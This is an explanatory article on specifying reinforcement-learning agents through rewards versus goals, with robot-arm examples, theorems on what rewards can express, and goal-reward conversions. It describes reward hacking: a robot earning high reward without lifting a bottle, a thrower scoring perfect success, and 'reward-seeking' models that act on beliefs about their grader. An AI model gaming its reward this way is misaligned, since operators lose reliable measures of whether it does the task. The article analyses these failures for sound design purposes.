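# Rewards and goals as ways of specifying what a reinforcement-learning agent should do

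## Rewards and goals as two ways to tell an agent what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent tries actions in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions with good results become more likely. Someone must define which results are good, usually with a reward, a number that scores the agent's behaviour. Another way is to give the agent a goal, a description of the outcome people want, as an input alongside its observations. The two methods overlap a great deal, since most agents that take goals also learn from a reward that a program computes from the goal.

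### A robot arm, a block and a bin

Suppose a robot arm must put a block in a bin. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$, which might contain the arm's joint angles and velocities and the positions of the block and the bin, and takes an action $a$. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses motor voltages as the actions for a similar pick-and-place arm. Many simulators use something simpler, such as three numbers for the movement of the gripper and one for opening or closing it. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a reward.

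The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the actions. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is an episode. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return from step $t$ onwards is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

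The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward of 1 shrinks to about 0.67 after 20 steps of discounting and to about 0.36 after 50, so a policy that puts the block in the bin quickly gets a higher return than a slower one. If the block lands in the bin at step 50, the learner must also work out which of the earlier movements contributed to that result, a problem called credit assignment.

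One way to write the task is a dense reward, which scores partial progress at every step:

$$r(s,a) = -w_1 \lVert \text{gripper} - \text{block} \rVert - w_2 \lVert \text{block} - \text{bin} \rVert + w_3 \mathbf{1}[\text{grasped}] + w_4 \mathbf{1}[\text{in bin}] - w_5\,\text{jerk}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the designer chooses the weights $w_1$ to $w_5$. The last term penalizes jerky motion, as Sutton and Barto suggest in their own robot arm example.

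Real dense rewards look much like this but take more tuning. In the pick-and-place task of robosuite, a simulator for robot arms, the agent gets up to 0.1 for bringing the gripper near an object, 0.35 for grasping it, up to 0.5 for lifting it, up to 0.7 for holding it near the bin, and 1.0 once it is in the bin. The function returns only the highest reward that applies, not the sum. These numbers work because every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and an object in the bin earns 1.0 at each remaining step. If a designer changed one setting so that success ended the episode, two steps of holding the object over the bin would earn up to 1.4, more than the single 1.0 for letting go.

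The reward for a ball-in-bin task in another simulator is similarly delicate. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.place_sphere*, the reward is at most 2 while the gripper approaches the ball, between 4 and 5 while it carries the ball, and 13 on success. Once the ball is in position, the reward is 6 plus the average of three terms, which reward letting go, keeping the ball still and keeping the robot still. The two stillness terms are at most 1 each. The programmers set the term for letting go to 16 because, according to their comment in the code, it has to exceed the reward for keeping the robot still.

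A sparse reward drops all of this and depends only on success: 1 if the block is in the bin, 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto argue for rewards of this kind because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, might learn to take them even when that loses the game. But Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022) point out in their survey, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, that most early attempts fail and a standard learner gets nothing from them under a sparse reward. Adding a penalty for distance from the target gives the learner feedback on these attempts, but it can also trap an agent that has to move away from the target before reaching it, such as an arm that must lift a block back and over the wall of the bin.

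A sparse reward can also take some work to write. ManiSkill's success test for "in the bin" has four conditions: the ball's centre is within 5 mm of the right spot horizontally, it is within 5 mm of the right height, the ball is still, and the gripper has let go.

The remaining way to write the task is to give the policy the outcome itself. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated Fetch robot arm. Their goal $g$ is three numbers, the position where the block should end up, and the policy receives them at every step as an additional input. The reward compares the block's position with the goal, and the policy now depends on the goal too:

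$$r(s,g) = \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert \le \varepsilon\big], \qquad \pi(a \mid s, g)$$

The function $\phi$ extracts from the state the part that the goal describes (here the block's position), and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. Plappert and colleagues used 5 cm, with a reward of 0 for success and −1 for every other step, which comes to the same test on a shifted scale. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the general form as $r(s,a,g)$, because a reward can also depend on the action. Training then maximises the expected return averaged over many goals:

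$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, g)\Big]$$

Each episode uses a new goal drawn from the distribution $p(g)$. The result is one goal-conditioned policy that can move the block to many places, including the bin.

### The two roles of a goal

The goal $g$ has two separate roles in that setup. It appears in the reward, where it defines the training signal, and in the policy, where it is an input that somebody can set when the robot is in use, long after training has stopped.

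*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) uses different information to tell the agent what to do and to score it. Its simulated Fetch arm had to lift a block to a chosen place in the air. The policy received the goal as a picture of the block in that place. The reward was 1 if the block's measured position was within a tolerance of the target position, and 0 otherwise. So training in simulation required exact coordinates, but a user of the trained arm would need only the picture.

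An ordinary reward function changes the network's weights during training, but the policy normally runs without it once training ends. Turner (2022) builds on this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that rewarding an agent for putting trash away reinforces its trash-collecting behaviour but does not necessarily make the trained agent care about the reward. The argument covers methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a learned model of the world. However, a network can learn about its reward without receiving it as an input. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog use the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards.

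Mathematically, a goal can be treated as part of the state. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) treats the pair $(s, g)$ as one larger state in which $g$ stays fixed for the whole episode, so goal-conditioned learning becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In practice, $g$ differs from the rest of the input because a person can set it at will. In ManiSkill's ball task, the policy receives the bin's position, which changes between episodes, so the arm can learn to follow it. But a person can change where the ball goes only by moving the bin, and there is no input for telling the arm to leave the ball on the table.

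Rewards can also be an input to the policy, though most reward-trained agents have no such input. Liu and colleagues describe policies of the form $\pi(a \mid s, R)$, where a user specifies a total return $R$ and the policy selects actions meant to produce it.

### The forms that goals take

A goal needs a format the policy can process and a test for whether the agent has reached the goal. Four formats are common.

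| Form of goal | For the block and the bin | Success test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates | the position $(x, y, z)$ where the block should be | the distance from block to target is within a tolerance |
| Image | a picture of the block lying in the bin | the measured positions match, or the two pictures have similar compressed codes |
| Set of facts | {in(block, bin)} | every fact in the set is true in the current state |
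| Sentence | "put the block in the bin" | a program, a learned model or a person judges whether the state fits the sentence |

When a goal is given as coordinates, the tolerance is part of the specification and can change the task unnoticed. The bin in ManiSkill's task is about 5 cm wide on the outside. Under the 5 cm tolerance of the Fetch tasks, a ball resting on the table against the bin's outer wall would count as a success. For a robot hand that turns a block, Plappert and colleagues needed two tolerances, 1 cm for position and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) for rotation. Coordinates can also represent quantities other than location. Liu and colleagues list a simulated cheetah whose goal is a running speed.

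A goal image is easy for a person to supply, but it includes details that aren't part of the goal. A photograph of the block in the bin also shows the arm's position, and matching the photograph exactly would require the arm to return to that position. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, the goal images showed the arm in a random position, but the reward depended only on the block.

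A goal can also be written as a set of facts that must be true. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, describe both states and goals as sets of simple statements, such as on(a, b) for "block a is on block b". A state $s$ satisfies the goal $G$ when it contains every statement in the goal ($G \subseteq s$). Anything the goal omits can be true or false. This test is exact and needs no tolerance, but on a real robot somebody still has to write the detector that decides whether in(block, bin) is true.

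Goals written as sentences are the easiest for people to specify but the hardest to check, because a system has to turn the words into something it can compare with a state. It can use a learned numerical code or, as Liu and colleagues describe for restricted vocabularies, a fixed list of relations such as "close" and "above".

### From delivery robots to present use

The idea is more than thirty years old. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm called DG-learning for agents whose goals change while they run. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the example of a delivery robot that keeps receiving new errands. The algorithm has no reward function at all. It keeps a table of estimates $DG(s, a, g)$, the expected number of steps to reach $g$ from $s$ if the agent starts with action $a$. After each action, which leads to some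 new state $s'$, it updates the table:

$$DG(s,a,g) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,DG(s,a,g) + \alpha\big(1 + \min_{a'} DG(s',a',g)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new observation moves the distance estimate. A goal already reached has distance 0. The policy takes the action with the smallest estimated distance to the current goal.

One step of experience can update the estimates for every goal, because where a move north takes the robot doesn't depend on which goal it is pursuing. With these shared updates, Kaelbling reports, the algorithm learned to reach changing goals from about a tenth of the data needed by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action. However, the table grows quickly. A grid of 100 squares with four actions needs 40,000 entries, compared with 400 for Q-learning with a single reward function.

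In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a learned function $V(s, g; \theta)$, such as a neural network with weights $\theta$, which estimates the return from state $s$ when the goal is $g$. They built on Horde, a 2011 system that learned a separate value function for each goal. A single function can exploit the similarity between nearby goals. In one experiment they trained it only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and its estimates could still guide an agent to goals in the fourth room. Unlike Kaelbling, they defined a reward for each goal, which in the simplest case was 1 for entering the goal state and 0 otherwise.

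Most later work keeps that reward. In 2017 researchers added hindsight relabelling, which reuses a failed attempt as a successful example of reaching the state it did reach. In 2018 the robot tasks of Plappert and colleagues gave the field a common interface. Each observation contains a desired goal and an achieved goal, and a program can recompute the reward for any goal. The same interface appears in UniROS's *VX300S — Pick-and-Place*, a robot task that users can run with a sparse reward, with a dense reward or as a goal environment.

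The basic definition had hardly changed by 2026. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still describes a single policy for many target states and traces the idea to Kaelbling and to Schaul and colleagues. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) notes that the uses have spread from navigation by coordinates to robots that work from camera images and software that operates digital interfaces.

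### Four control properties

The choice between a reward and a goal also affects what people can do with an agent during and after training. Four such control properties are useful for comparing rewards and goals.

*Redirecting without retraining* means giving a trained agent a new task without changing its weights. If the bin moves to the other end of the table, the user of a goal-conditioned arm changes the three numbers that specify the goal. If the arm learned from a reward tied to one fixed location, the user has to edit the reward and train it again. Isaac Lab - Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task* gives a training time of about six hours for an arm that lifts objects to commanded positions, using one professional graphics card and 512 simulated copies running at once. The trained arm then accepts new target positions as commands. However, a three-number goal can't express "and don't spill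 anything", and the policy may do badly on goals unlike those it trained on.

*Restricting the means* is controlling how the agent achieves the outcome. A reward can penalise jerky motion, or contact with a glass beside the bin. A goal that specifies only the block's final position lets the agent take any route. Dense rewards can also restrict the means unintentionally. Plappert and colleagues suspected this in their robot-hand tasks, where it may be better to grasp an object properly before turning it, but a reward for getting closer to the target pose favours turning it straight away.

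*Predicting behaviour from the specification* means working out what the agent will do by reading its reward or goal. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) formalises this as deciding whether an optimal solution to a given task and objective could produce a given sequence of states and actions. In the paper, an objective is underspecified for a particular behaviour if other behaviours would also be optimal. It is overspecified if it makes only that behaviour optimal but a smaller objective would do the same. By this definition, {in(block, bin)} is underspecified whenever two equally short routes lead to the bin, even if nobody minds which one the arm takes. The definition also concerns optimal behaviour, and a trained network may fall well short of that, so someone could understand the specification perfectly and still mispredict what the robot will do.

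*Noticing failure* is the ability to tell from the available measurements that the agent isn't doing the task. The total of a dense reward is a poor guide. An engineer's log on Classmethod's technical blog describes a robot learning to grasp and lift a bottle. Near the end of training, its mean reward was about +0.91, but its rate of successful lifts was zero. In playback, the hand touched the bottle from the wrong position and pushed it away or knocked it over. The engineer could see the problem in the numbers because the log tracked lifts separately from reward.

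A goal's success test provides that kind of separate check if it tests the right thing. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual success rate counts any episode in which the agent reaches the goal region at least once. An agent can pass through the target without stopping and still score well, so the paper also measures how much time the agent spends at the goal. In the arm-and-block example, a block that bounces into the bin and out again would pass a test that requires only a moment of contact, but it would fail ManiSkill's test, which requires the object to be in place, still and not held by the gripper.

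## Mathematical results on what rewards and goals can express

The reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward that the agent receives over time. Sutton proposed it in 2004. If it is false, some tasks need a different kind of specification. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

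### When a reward can represent a preference

Bowling and colleagues start from a person who compares histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. The person also compares gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. Their theorem puts five conditions on these comparisons. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
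- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step.

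The first four conditions are enough to give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, and a reward follows at once: pay the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step causes. The trouble is that this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step. The fifth condition closes the gap. A preference satisfies all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that

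$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front of it. Because the discount can vary from step to step, the theorem covers tasks that end as well as tasks that go on forever.

So the hypothesis is true for people whose preferences meet the conditions, but some reasonable preferences don't meet them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis excludes goals that people can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. If someone can't rank the two and doesn't consider them equally good, their preferences violate completeness.

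Limits on side effects can violate independence. Suppose an operator wants an arm to move as many blocks as possible while breaking at most half a glass per shift on average. A careful policy moves 10 blocks a shift and breaks nothing. A hasty policy moves 30 and breaks one glass, so the operator prefers the careful policy. Then suppose a coin flip decides before each shift whether the arm runs. The hasty policy now averages 15 blocks and half a broken glass per shift, which is within the limit, and it beats the careful policy's average of 5 blocks. The operator's preference reverses, although the same coin flip applies to both policies.

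No fixed penalty reproduces that reversal. If the reward is 1 per block minus $w$ per glass, then with or without the coin flip, the careful policy scores higher when $w$ is above 20 and the hasty policy scores higher when $w$ is below 20. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems, where an agent maximises one total while keeping another within a limit, can violate both independence and continuity. This matters for restricting the means, because a limit on average damage is a natural requirement for a robot.

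A preference for low risk causes a different problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. If its designer cares enough about a predictable total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received first. A Markov reward can't produce this behaviour unless the state includes the first result.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a language, with preferences over behaviour as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. This comparison helps in understanding the results below, many of which concern whether one language can be translated into another.

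### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, for some environments and some choices of acceptable policies, no Markov reward ranks exactly those policies above all others. They also proved that a Markov reward cannot always reproduce a person's ranking of policies, or of whole sequences of states and actions.

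To see why, suppose a robot sorts two blocks by dropping each down a left or a right chute. Its operator wants one block in each chute, in either order. The state records only which block the robot is holding. The first drop earns a reward of $a_L$ or $a_R$, depending on the chute, and the second earns $b_L$ or $b_R$.

| First block | Second block | Acceptable? | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
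| left | left | no | $a_L + \gamma b_L$ |
| left | right | yes | $a_L + \gamma b_R$ |
| right | left | yes | $a_R + \gamma b_L$ |
| right | right | no | $a_R + \gamma b_R$ |

The two acceptable returns add up to $a_L + a_R + \gamma b_L + \gamma b_R$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher too, so no choice of the four numbers works. This is a version of a two-state example from Abel and colleagues. They also give a simpler-sounding task with the same problem, which is to always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

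The example violates the fifth condition of Bowling and colleagues because the value of dropping the second block on the left depends on where the first one went. If the state also records which chute the first block went into, a reward of 1 for using the other chute is enough. Goals have the same limitation. A success test based only on which block the robot is holding can't show whether each chute has one block. Once the state includes the contents of the chutes, "one block in each" works as both a goal and a reward.

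Abel and colleagues' second type of counterexample involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish between them, since they produce identical behaviour. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of rewards, because they hold that a preference must be about what happens.

Abel and colleagues measured how often a reward could express randomly generated tasks. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share with a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks people want aren't random sets of policies, so these figures are weak evidence of how common inexpressible tasks are in engineering.

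An efficient algorithm can also find a suitable reward for a particular task or determine that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and uses linear programming to look for rewards that separate the two groups. A designer needs a complete model of the environment to run it, and the reward it finds may not work in other environments. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

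Several reward signals together can express more than a single signal can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can characterise that set. Two rewards are enough for the sorting robot. One is positive for each block in the left chute, the other is positive for each block in the right chute, and a policy is acceptable if both totals are above zero. However, with several rewards the agent no longer has a single number to maximise.

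*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. One of them, linear temporal logic, lets a designer write conditions on a whole episode, such as "the block is eventually in the bin and the arm never touches the glass", and ranks policies by the probability that the condition is met. Another, the reward machine, adds a small memory to a reward, which is all the sorting robot needs. Each can express tasks that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are impractical to optimise in general, so a designer who wants more expressive power will probably find it harder to train the agent.

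### Turning a goal into a reward

Rani and colleagues compared goals and rewards for the case where a goal is a set of facts and actions have predictable results. The best plan for a goal is the shortest sequence of actions that ends with every goal fact true. In the reward version of the task, the agent can also end the episode with an exit action.

The first proposition is that some behaviours are optimal for a reward but not for any goal. Suppose a robot arm can carry a block straight to the bin in four steps, but the user wants it to take six and pass in front of an inspection camera. Both routes end in the same state, so any goal that is true at the end of the long route is also true at the end of the short one. The shortest plan therefore never passes the camera.

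To complete the proof, Rani and colleagues need a reward under which the long route is optimal, and they use a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that leaves the arm motionless. This proves the proposition as worded, but the reward is underspecified by the paper's own definition and doesn't give the user a way to ask for the inspection.

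A stronger case is easy to build. Give the agent 0 for the wanted action in each state along the route, including the exit action at the end, and −1 for any other action anywhere. An arm that follows the whole route gets a return of 0. An arm that first departs from it at step $t$ loses $\gamma^t$ at that point and can't earn it back, because no reward is positive:

$$G_{\text{wanted}} = 0, \qquad G_{\text{other}} \le -\gamma^t < 0.$$

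The wanted route is now the only optimal behaviour. The argument works only if $\gamma$ is above zero and the route never visits the same state twice, since a repeated state might require two different actions. It also requires rewards to be assigned to whole states. Rani and colleagues instead assign a number to each fact-action pair and add up the numbers for the facts that are true. Such a sum can't always reproduce the pattern of 0 and −1.

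However, the designer of this reward has to know the entire route in advance, and it would then be simpler to program the arm to follow it. Goals can also specify this task if the state records whether the block has been inspected. If inspected(block) becomes true when the block is in front of the camera and stays true, the goal {inspected(block), in(block, bin)} sends the arm past the camera by the shortest available route.

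The second proposition is the reverse, that any correct goal yields a correct reward. The agent receives a positive reward for taking the exit action when the goal facts are true, and zero otherwise. Discounting then favours the shortest plan.

The recipe as written gives a fixed reward for each goal fact that is true at the exit, so an agent can earn some reward without achieving the whole goal. Suppose the goal is to have two blocks in the bin, and each block takes five steps. Stopping after the first block has a discounted return of $\gamma^5$, and moving both has a return of $2\gamma^{10}$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, these are 0.90 and 1.63, so the optimal policy moves both blocks. With $\gamma = 0.8$, they are 0.33 and 0.21, so the optimal policy stops after one. Giving a single reward only when every goal fact is true fixes this flaw, and the proposition then holds for any discount factor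 between 0 and 1.

### Turning a reward into a goal

A dense reward scores every step, while a goal describes only an outcome, so it's less obvious that the translation also works in reverse. Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues showed in 2026 that it does, in the blog post *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*. They first rescale the rewards so that the lowest possible reward is 0 and the highest is 1. Then they add two states that the agent can never leave, a success state $g_+$ and a failure state $g_-$. After each action, one of three things happens:

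$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{the task continues as before} &\quad \text{with probability } \gamma\\
\text{the agent moves to } g_+ &\quad \text{with probability } (1-\gamma)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{the agent moves to } g_- &\quad \text{with probability } (1-\gamma)\,(1-r(s,a))
\end{aligned}
$$

The discount factor is now the probability of continuing, and the reward is now the probability that an ending counts as a success. The agent's only goal is to reach $g_+$.

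To see why this preserves the task, number the steps from $t = 0$ and consider the chance that success comes straight after step $t$. The task must have continued $t$ times, which has probability $\gamma^t$. It must then stop, with probability $1-\gamma$, and the stop must count as a success, with probability equal to the reward at that step. Adding this up over all steps gives

$$P(\text{reach } g_+) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

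The right-hand side is the ordinary expected return multiplied by the constant $1-\gamma$. A policy that maximises one therefore maximises the other.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that earns a steady reward of 0.5 has a discounted return of 5, so its success probability is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. This is what we should expect, because the task always stops eventually and each stop has an even chance of being a success. A second policy earns 0 for three steps and then 1 forever. It fails if the task stops during those three steps and succeeds if the task stops later, so its success probability is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The second policy is better in both versions of the task. With seven steps of 0 instead of three, its success probability would be 0.478, and the steady policy would be better.

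The two problems match exactly only if the agent doesn't discount the added goal a second time. If it discounts again by a factor of 0.99, the new problem is equivalent to the original one with a discount factor of $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$, and the best policy may change.

The agent can enter the success state, $g_+$, from any state where the reward is above zero, and $g_+$ doesn't correspond to an outcome a person could picture, such as a block in a bin. If an arm earns 0.5 for holding a block over the bin, the task may end there and count as a success with the block still in the gripper. Another attempt with exactly the same movements may count as a failure. The conversion also removes the main practical advantage of a goal. Every reward function becomes the same goal, $g_+$, and the differences between tasks move into the transition probabilities, so a user who wants the block somewhere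 else has to change those probabilities instead of choosing a different goal.

### Why the same best policy can be harder to learn

Two problems can have the same optimal policy but give an agent very different information as it learns. Abel and colleagues separate two roles of reward, defining the task and guiding the agent as it learns, and their theorems cover only the first. The conversion preserves the definition of the task but removes most of the guidance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns a reward of 0.5 in the original problem sees 0.5 every time. In the converted problem, the same action leads to nothing unusual 90% of the time, success 5% and failure 5%, so the agent has to estimate the 0.5 from how often each outcome occurs.

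Zheng and colleagues tested this on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 squares where an agent walks from a random start to a goal square without stepping off a cliff. The original reward is 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere and −100 on the cliff. They trained Q-learning on 100,000 recorded steps from the original problem and four goal-reaching methods on 100,000 steps from the converted one: goal-conditioned Q-learning, the same method with hindsight relabelling, contrastive reinforcement learning and a method that learns shortest distances. Q-learning soon reached the goal square in every test, and none of the goal-reaching methods matched it consistently.

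The rewards in this task make the conversion especially hard to learn from. Rescaling turns 0, −1 and −100 into 1, 0.99 and 0. An agent that wanders forever without falling off the cliff therefore has a 99% chance of reaching $g_+$, and one that starts on the goal square and stays there has a 100% chance, so getting to the goal can raise the probability of success by at most 0.01. The two agents can be told apart from a single step of the original reward, but counting successes would take about 400 attempts by the wandering agent before the gap was twice the standard error.

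Hindsight relabelling made little difference in this experiment. Relabelling helps when practice at reaching nearby places also teaches the agent how to reach distant ones, but here the goal isn't near anything, and knowing how to walk to a particular square doesn't tell the agent which squares have a high chance of leading to $g_+$.

The results on River Swim were more mixed. In this task, an agent with unreliable movement tries to swim along a chain of states. It gets a reward of 1 at the far end and a distracting reward of 0.005 for turning back. On short rivers, Q-learning on the original reward learned faster than goal-conditioned Q-learning on the converted problem. On longer rivers with longer episodes, the converted version did as well or better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the conversion may help exploration over long horizons, but they don't find their preliminary experiments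 encouraging for using goal-reaching algorithms on reward problems in general. Both tasks are tiny, and the runs used four and five random seeds, so any conclusion about when the conversion is useful is much less certain than the theorem.

### Reaching a goal and staying there

Even a simple goal such as "the block is in the bin" does not specify whether the block has to stay there. The usual objective in goal-conditioned learning rewards the agent for every step it spends at the goal, so the best policy is to reach the goal and stay there. The shortest-path version ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal, so what happens afterward does not count.

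*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three objectives that researchers often treat as interchangeable. With a persistent goal, the agent receives a reward each time it is at the goal. With exact timing, the agent receives a reward only if it is at the goal at one particular step. With an opportunity window, the agent receives a single reward for its first arrival before a deadline. The paper proves that in some environments all three objectives have different optimal policies.

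A choice between throwing a block and carrying it shows how far apart they can be. The thrown block is in the bin at step 1, then bounces out and rolls away for good. The carried block arrives at step 5 and stays. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formulas of Modirshanechi and colleagues give these scores:

| Objective | Throw | Carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent goal | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Window of 10 steps, earlier is better | 1.00 | 0.66 |
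| In the bin at exactly step 10 | 0 | 1 |

An engineer who trained the arm on the window objective would get a robot that throws, and its recorded success rate would be perfect.

The objectives can also favor different levels of risk. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe an agent that can jump across a river, which succeeds perhaps 8% of the time, or take a slower route over a bridge. The bridge is the better choice if the agent has time to cross it, but if the deadline is too close, jumping is its only chance of getting the reward.

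In other cases the differences disappear. If the window never closes, the persistent and window objectives have the same optimal policies among those that don't change over time. If actions have predictable results, the shortest path is optimal for both objectives, even with a deadline. If the agent can wait in any state, then for both exact timing and an undiscounted window, it is optimal to reach the goal as reliably as possible before the deadline and wait there.

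The thrown block doesn't contradict the second of these results, even though its bounce is perfectly predictable and the objectives still conflict, because Modirshanechi and colleagues assume that a goal specifies the complete state. If the goal included the block's speed, a block flying through the bin wouldn't satisfy it. Two agents at the same complete goal state have the same options from then on, however they got there. Most robot goals specify only part of the state, such as the block's position, so two policies can satisfy the same goal at the same moment and then have very different futures. Modirshanechi and colleagues list such goals as a limitation of their theory, giving the example of a location goal for an agent whose state also includes its velocity.

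The choice of objective also affects which algorithm is suitable. Contrastive reinforcement learning relies on the mathematics of the persistent goal. The simplest form of hindsight relabelling uses the last state of a failed attempt as the new goal, which is closer to exact timing. Training a method on one objective and evaluating it on another can therefore make it look worse than it is.

### Why a reward based on distance can miss the goal

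Designers often sidestep the question of success by penalising distance from the target at every step. Control engineers usually square the distance, which makes the mathematics convenient. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, compared this quadratic objective with one that rewards being near the goal. If $x_t$ is the system's position relative to the goal, the two are

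$$J_{\text{quad}} = -\tfrac12\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert x_t\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{goal}} = \sum_t \gamma^t e^{-\lVert x_t\rVert^2/2}.$$

Each term of the second sum is 1 at the goal and falls almost to zero a few units away, so it acts like a smooth version of a sparse reward. For a system that starts far away and reaches the goal after $T$ steps, $J_{\text{goal}}$ is about $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, which depends on the arrival time and hardly at all on the route. But $J_{\text{quad}}$ is dominated by the large distances early on.

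Suppose an arm starts 2 units from its target, with a wall in between. Policy A stays where it is. Policy B backs away to a distance of 4, spends five steps getting around the wall, and then stays at the target. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the scores are:

| | Policy A: stays at distance 2 | Policy B: goes around the wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic objective | −20.0 | −32.8 |
| Goal-oriented objective | 1.35 | 5.91 |

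The quadratic objective ranks the policy that never reaches the goal above the one that does. Five steps at distance 4 incur a larger total penalty than staying at distance 2 forever, because squaring makes the penalty per step four times as large and discounting shrinks later penalties. With $\gamma = 0.98$ the ranking would reverse, so the failure depends on the numbers, and a designer might not notice it until one of them changed.

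Lawrence and Mesbah prove an inequality between the two objectives. Leaving out the cost of control effort, it is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[J_{\text{quad}}] \;\le\; \log\big((1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[J_{\text{goal}}]\big).$$

It follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. A good quadratic score therefore guarantees a minimum goal-oriented score, but a policy with a poor quadratic score may still do well at the goal. For policy A, both sides equal −2 because its distance never changes. For policy B, the left side is about −3.3 and the right side about −0.5, so the quadratic score greatly understates how well the policy does at the goal.

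They also prove that for a linear system with random noise, the best goal-oriented policy does better on the goal-oriented objective than any linear quadratic regulator, the standard controller for quadratic costs. The regulator would do better on quadratic cost, which it is designed to minimise. The result shows that the two objectives favour different behaviour, and designers still have to decide which they want.

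A simulation with a double pendulum is more informative, because anyone can see whether the pendulum is upright. Lawrence and Mesbah trained neural network controllers to swing it up from rest and balance it, using each objective with two optimisers, Adam and SOAP. With SOAP, the controller trained on the goal-oriented objective consistently balanced both links, while the one trained on the quadratic objective balanced them only briefly. Neither objective worked reliably with Adam, so the optimiser mattered too. These results are limited evidence because they come from only four controllers on one task.

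They then trained six agents to hold a chemical reactor at a target concentration and tested each in 1,000 episodes with randomly chosen reaction parameters. The goal-oriented agents spent more time near the target when they were trained with the same kind of uncertainty. The quadratic agents performed about equally with and without it. The measure of time near the target had the same bell-shaped form as the goal-oriented reward, which gave the goal-oriented agents an advantage.

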